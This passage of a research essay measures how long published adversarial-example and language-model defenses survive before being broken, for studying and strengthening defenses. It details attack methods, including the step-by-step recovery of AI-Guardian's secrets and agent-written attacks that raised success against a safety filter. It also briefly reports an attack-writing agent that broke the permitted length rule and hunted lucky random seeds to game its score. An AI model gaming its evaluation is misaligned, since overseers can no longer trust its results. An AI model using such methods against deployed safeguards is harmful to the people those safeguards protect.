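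*Software Updates Strategies* (2022) is the closest study in design. It uses a Kaplan–Meier curve for the time from a vulnerability's publication to the first known campaign that exploited it. Advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that often have state backing, ran the campaigns. Roughly 40% of the vulnerabilities had a negative delay because a campaign exploited them before they appeared in the public database. Counting from a defense's first public version avoids most negative delays, since outsiders can rarely attack a method before anyone has described it.

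The website robust-ml is one of two public lists that could supply the defenses. It pairs published white-box defenses with outside analyses of them, and records each defense's threat model and claim. But it includes only defenses and analyses with public code, so a study based on it would miss the defenses that are hardest to test.

Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples is much broader. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The same source announces a continuation that selects new papers automatically. The list mixes attacks, defenses and theory, so anyone calculating a delay from it would first have to identify the defenses.

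A researcher could then draw 100 defenses at random from a single year and search for the first valid break of each. If half were still unbroken after a given time, the standard error of that estimate would be about five percentage points, or more if many of the breaks came from the same papers. The researcher should also record the date of the first serious outside attack on each defense, whether or not it succeeded. Failed attacks are rarely published, so the researcher would probably have to write to people who attack defenses and ask what they had tried.

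## Testing whether the delay has shrunk as attack tools improved

There is strong evidence that attack tools have improved since 2015, but the evidence that better tools reduce the effort of breaking a defense is mixed. Expecting recent defenses to be broken sooner than old ones also requires assuming that less effort means a shorter delay. This is the weakest premise, because most of the delay usually passes before anyone starts work on an attack.

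### Attack tools from 2016 to 2026

When Carlini and Wagner published their three attacks in August 2016, they released the code and asked designers of future defenses to test against it. One improvement was in the loss. Earlier attacks usually computed it from the network's probabilities, which gave them no gradient to follow on a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner used the scores behind those probabilities instead. In its simplest form, their loss is

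(highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class),

which is positive whenever the network gets the image wrong.

Shared libraries such as Foolbox and ART later collected the standard attacks, so a researcher could run them on a new model without programming each one. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues added general methods for attacking defenses whose gradients are useless. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defenses they studied without new techniques, and concluded that designers were using the existing tools badly.

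AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in March 2020, was meant to remove the need for skill in attacking a defense. The usual attack moves an image in steps of a fixed size, and a badly chosen size can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. It also halves the step size if the best result has stopped improving.

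AutoAttack also uses a new loss,

(z_wrong − z_y) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_wrong is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network can't hide its gradient by inflating its scores, as distilled networks had done. The package also includes an attack that uses no gradient at all.

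Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers without adjusting it for any of them. Of the 49 models that used no randomness, 13 lost more than ten points of robust accuracy.

The results on those 13 models overstate the advance since 2016. Croce and Hein also compared attacks on 43 models, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The standard attack with the usual loss left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Switching to Carlini and Wagner's 2016 loss lowered this to 50.4%, and AutoAttack's step rule and new loss lowered it to 48.5%. A researcher who already used the 2016 loss would have gained only about two points on average, though on individual models the older loss could leave accuracy up to 21 points higher than the new one did. The larger benefit was that people with little experience could now run a strong test.

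Tramèr and colleagues had written that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They broke known adaptive attacks into reusable parts: the basic attack and its settings, the loss, and changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or substituting an approximate gradient. Their program tries combinations on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter of them, doubles the sample and repeats. On 10 of 24 defenses, the attacks it found were clearly stronger than AutoAttack, fooling the model on 3.0% to 50.8% more images. On the other 14, they were about as strong and typically twice as fast. Yao and colleagues said that no automatic method could yet invent a truly new attack.

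Since then, language models have begun to write attacks as well as run them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking agent trained through self-play against a defending model. The goal is an agent that works against any target without special preparation. Attack tools have clearly improved, and the largest recent change is that a person has to do less of the work.

### How much effort a break takes

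The best record of an expert's effort is the screen recording Carlini made while breaking the honeypot defense in 2020. He opened the code for the first time at the start of the recording. After 44 minutes he had reproduced the published result, and at 59 minutes he began to build a stronger attack. At 72 minutes the detector was doing worse than random guessing. He spent the rest of the two-and-a-half-hour recording strengthening the attack further.

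In the paper on the attack, Carlini says that this was typical and that the thirteen defenses had taken about as long. He and three colleagues worked on those for two months, so they presumably spent most of that time choosing defenses, reading, following ideas that failed, and writing. The recording also leaves out the time it took to obtain the code. Even so, by 2020 an expert with working code could break a typical defense in an afternoon, so later tools could save little effort.

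*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) broke AI-Guardian, a defense from the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its paper had claimed robustness even when an attacker could change pixels by more than their full range. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code to Carlini's instructions, but this did not save him any time.

AI-Guardian depends on three secrets. A mask M marks certain pixels, a pattern Z replaces whatever the image had there, and a permutation P shuffles the class labels. The defender trains the network f to give ordinary images their correct labels and patterned images the shuffled ones. To classify an image x, the server computes

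t(x) = M·x + (1 − M)·Z, and then P⁻¹[f(t(x))].

The attacker may know f and query the defended system for its scores, but does not know M, Z or P. An image crafted to fool only f is then supposed to fail against the defended system.

Carlini's attack recovers the secrets one at a time. To find the mask, the attacker sends a blank image and then one image for each pixel, with only that pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores unchanged, the defense must be overwriting it. For a 28 by 28 digit this takes 785 queries. Finding the permutation requires no queries, because training has made it unusually easy to change f's output from each label to its shuffled partner. The attacker can then find the pattern by gradient descent, reusing answers from the earlier queries. In tests on 100 models, all three steps worked every time. Knowing all three secrets, Carlini cut robust accuracy from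 a claimed 98% to 8%, and AI-Guardian's designers accepted that the attack worked.

Carlini was sure he could have written the attack faster by hand. GPT-4 produced each piece of code in under a minute, but he had to choose every step, fix some bugs and keep correcting the same kinds of mistake. He compared working with it to advising four undergraduates who were new to the subject on an earlier project. The comparison suggests that GPT-4 had begun to replace the assistant's work but not the expert's. Carlini described a typical break as a few hours of work, as he had in 2020.

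*AutoAdvExBench* tests what happens without the expert. An agent receives a defense's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images by itself. In the preprint, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. The version they published in July 2025 has higher figures:

| Attacker | Exercise versions broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
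| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercise versions are real defenses that teachers rewrote to be short and easy to analyse. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the two Claude models did almost equally well on these, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the real defenses. Evidently both models could attack a simple implementation, and the newer one was much better at handling untidy research code. In the preprint's tests, giving the agent a paper that already described a successful attack made little difference, which also suggests that the hard part was carrying out the attack. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so agents can probably now do much better than 37%.

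In a group result, a defense counts as broken if any agent in the group breaks it, and the benchmark includes only defenses that a person had already got running. The result therefore doesn't show what share of all published defenses an agent could break.

Agents can also improve on human-designed attacks. *Claudini*, first posted in March 2026, gave agents a library of 33 earlier attacks on language models. An agent wrote a new attack program, ran it within a fixed computing budget, read the score and tried again, about 100 times. The agents practised by forcing three small, unrelated models to produce random strings of text. The best resulting programs then made the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign print a planted word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier automated method succeeded in 82%, even after automatic tuning. A separate run raised the success rate against an OpenAI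 safety filter from 48% to 80%.

Most of this progress came from recombining and tuning published ideas. One agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a best loss of 0.12 on the practice task when it started with the full library of earlier attacks, but only 2.12 when it started with a single one (lower is better). In another run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to exceed the permitted length of the attack text and to search for random numbers that happened to score well. These tricks improved its practice score but didn't help on new cases, and a person still had to check the results.

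*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) claims that its agent cut weeks of work to about three hours, in which it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout with a success rate of about 85%. But the researchers did not time the same job done by hand, and the target was a model rather than a published defense.

The effort needed to break a defense has not fallen for every target, because some defenses have improved too. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost at less than $300 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and at $24 in the area where Grok did worst. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The estimates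 are for whole products with several layers of protection, so they are weak evidence about any single published defense, but they show that an attack can still be expensive with 2026 tools.

These results suggest that by 2020 experts already needed little effort to break a typical image defense, and that this stayed about the same until at least 2023. Attacks have since come to require less expertise and human attention, though the effort needed to break the best-protected language models may well have risen.

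### Why less effort may not shorten the delay

The delay before a defense is broken includes the wait until somebody starts an attack, the time spent working on it, and the time needed to publish the result. The honeypot defense stood for about seventeen months, or roughly 12,400 hours, and the recorded work on the attack took two and a half hours. A tool that broke the defense instantly would have shortened the delay by about 0.02%.

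Better tools could still shorten the delay by encouraging more people to attack defenses, or by letting the same people attack more of them. This hasn't obviously happened. In May 2024 Carlini, who had by then broken more than 30 published defenses, was surprised that dozens of people weren't racing to break those accepted by the most prestigious conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense accepted at one of four leading security conferences and sent him the attack before he had posted his own. The offer covered only papers whose main claim was a defense against adversarial examples. That he needed to offer an incentive suggests that breaking defenses does little for an academic career.

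Researchers gain little credit for breaking a single defense, and better tools may reduce that credit further. Carlini remarked in his honeypot paper that breaking a defense with ordinary gradient descent teaches few general lessons. Reviewers look for such lessons, so an attack that anyone could run with a standard package is harder to publish than one that required a new idea. Better tools can therefore reduce both the effort an attack takes and the reward for it, leaving the number of attacks about the same.

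However, there is evidence that the field favours attacks over defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 21 surveys of AI security. The 15 surveys that allowed a comparison cited an average of 2.15 attack papers for each defense paper. If attack papers are this common, a shortage of attackers seems unlikely to explain long delays.

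The ratio is less striking when the papers are totalled, because an average of ratios gives a small survey with few defense papers as much weight as a large one. Zhang's averages imply totals of about 878 attack papers and 557 defense papers across the surveys, or 1.6 to 1. In a separate set of 16 papers that organise existing research, Zhang found 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 to 1. In that set, security conferences published about twice as many attack papers as defense papers, while the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published slightly more defense papers.

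More importantly, most of these attack papers may not be about defenses. Zhang's count includes attacks that extract private training data, copy a model or fool an undefended classifier. A researcher can earn credit for finding a new way to make an ordinary model fail, without testing any defense. So even if Zhang is right that attacks are rewarded more than defenses, attacks on particular published defenses may still go unrewarded.

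Code that no longer runs also delays attacks, but AI tools might remove this obstacle. While attacking AI-Guardian, Carlini used GPT-4 to rebuild the defense from its description before he received the code, and later to convert the released model from one software framework to another. If agents can now do this work reliably, many neglected defenses will become much easier to test.

New defenses still appear without thorough tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reviewed earlier work on protecting AI agents that browse the web. WARD's designers had trained it against adaptive attacks in text. WebAgentGuard had been tested only against a fixed instruction aimed at it, and DeAction's designers had not considered attacks tailored to it. Improved attack tools had been available to all three teams.

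Better attack tools may lengthen the delay when designers use them before publishing. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, and *Claudini* proposes the same role for attack-writing agents. Designers who run such a test will discard their weakest ideas, so the defenses they publish should stand longer on average. This works only if they use the tool properly. AI-Guardian's paper included results from AutoAttack's main component, which succeeded on 20% of digits when it could change each pixel by up to 0.75 and on fewer than 10% when the limit was 1.0. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack was evidently not working.

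Better attack tools make little difference against a strong defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, nine years after Madry and colleagues published their version, although it scales poorly to large models.

Agents could shorten the delay sharply if somebody ran them on every new defense as it appeared. At 2025 success rates, they would break more than a third of the defenses with working code, probably within days. Nobody would have to choose which defense to attack or care about the credit, though someone would still have to pay for the computing, check the results and publish them. None of the first breaks in this record came from such a service. The October 2025 study of language-model defenses came closest, because two of its four kinds of attacker used language models, but people chose its twelve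 defenses, and most of them had been public for at least six months.

### Why recent defenses appear to fall faster

Grouping broken defenses by year of publication and comparing their average delays will show a fall even if defenses last as long as they used to. A broken defense published a year ago can have lasted at most a year, while one from 2016 can have lasted ten.

Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a constant mean of μ months, so that an unbroken defense has the same chance of being broken in any month, whatever its age. For defenses published a months ago, the average delay of those already broken is

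μ − a / (e^(a/μ) − 1).

With μ = 24 months for every defense, the results are:

| Published | Share already broken | Average delay of the broken ones |
|---|---|---|
| 120 months ago | 99% | 23.2 months |
| 60 months ago | 92% | 18.6 months |
| 24 months ago | 63% | 10.0 months |
| 12 months ago | 39% | 5.5 months |

Every defense in the table faces the same risk of being broken. The last column makes it look as if defenses are now broken four times as fast as they were ten years ago, but the recent groups contain only the quick breaks because the slow ones haven't happened yet.

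Language-model defenses show the same pattern. The six broken defenses in the combined table that first appeared in 2024 stood for an average of about twelve months, using the midpoint where a date is vague. The seven that appeared in 2025 or later averaged about four months. But five of those seven were broken on 10 October 2025, when any defense published that year was at most about nine months old.

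Grouping defenses by the date of the break has the opposite effect, making delays seem to grow over time. In 2017 there were hardly any old defenses to break, so every delay had to be short. Among the image defenses in the table, all eleven broken before the end of February 2019 had stood for eight months or less, while the six broken from 2020 to 2023 had stood for between ten months and three years. Much of that increase comes from the age of the field rather than from better defenses. A new attack tool can add to the effect by breaking a backlog of old defenses, which produces a batch of long delays just when attacks have become easier.

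### Comparing defenses at the same age

A fair comparison gives every defense the same amount of time to fail. For example, it can use the share of each group broken within twelve months of publication, excluding defenses that have been public for less than that. In the model above, this share is 39% for every group. When follow-up is incomplete, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the same kind of figure.

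This comparison is possible for 36 of the 37 defenses in the combined table. The exception is Munirathinam's detector, which is too recent. The table omits AI-Guardian because the date it first became public is uncertain.

| Group | Defenses | Broken within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Image defenses, 2015–2022 | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Language-model defenses up to 2025 | 16 | 8 or 9 (50–56%) |
| – those public by the end of 2024 | 7 | 2 or 3 (29–43%) |
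| – those first public in 2025 | 9 | 6 (67%) |

The range reflects the uncertain date of the Protect AI detector. On these figures, language-model defenses were not broken faster than the older image defenses, despite a decade of better attack tools. The gap of four to ten points in favor of language-model defenses means little because its standard error is about 17 points, and larger still after accounting for breaks that came from the same paper.

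Within the language-model group, the share broken within a year rises from 2024 to 2025, as it would if delays were shrinking. However, most of the rise depends on when one team published its study. Five of the six breaks among the 2025 defenses come from that October study, and the sixth is the disputed break of Constitutional Classifiers. If the study had appeared seven months later, in May 2026, and nobody had broken the defenses in the meantime, only two or three of the nine 2025 defenses would have been broken within a year.

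The comparison has two deeper faults: the table isn't a random sample of defenses, and every entry from before 2023 protects an image classifier while every later one protects a language model. Any effect of better tools is therefore mixed up with the difference between attacking images and attacking text.

A better test would compare the nine ICLR 2018 defenses, six of which were broken within a year, with a later group from the same conference, but no later study provides one. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses for variety, and *AutoAdvExBench* included only defenses whose code still ran. Neither sample has the mix of strong, weak and neglected defenses that a conference accepts in a given year.

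The present record is probably too small to detect even a large change in the delay. If the mean delay had halved from 24 months to 12, the share of defenses broken within a year would have risen from 39% to 63%. With groups of 20 and 16, that 24-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so random variation could easily hide it. With random samples of 100 defenses from each of two years, it would be about three and a half standard errors, if the breaks were independent.

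The data don't support the claim that delays have shrunk, but they are too sparse to rule it out. There is a stronger case that delays will shrink in the next few years, since agents now do much of the work that used to have to wait for a handful of experts. This will depend on whether anyone routinely runs the agents on defenses that nobody has yet attacked.
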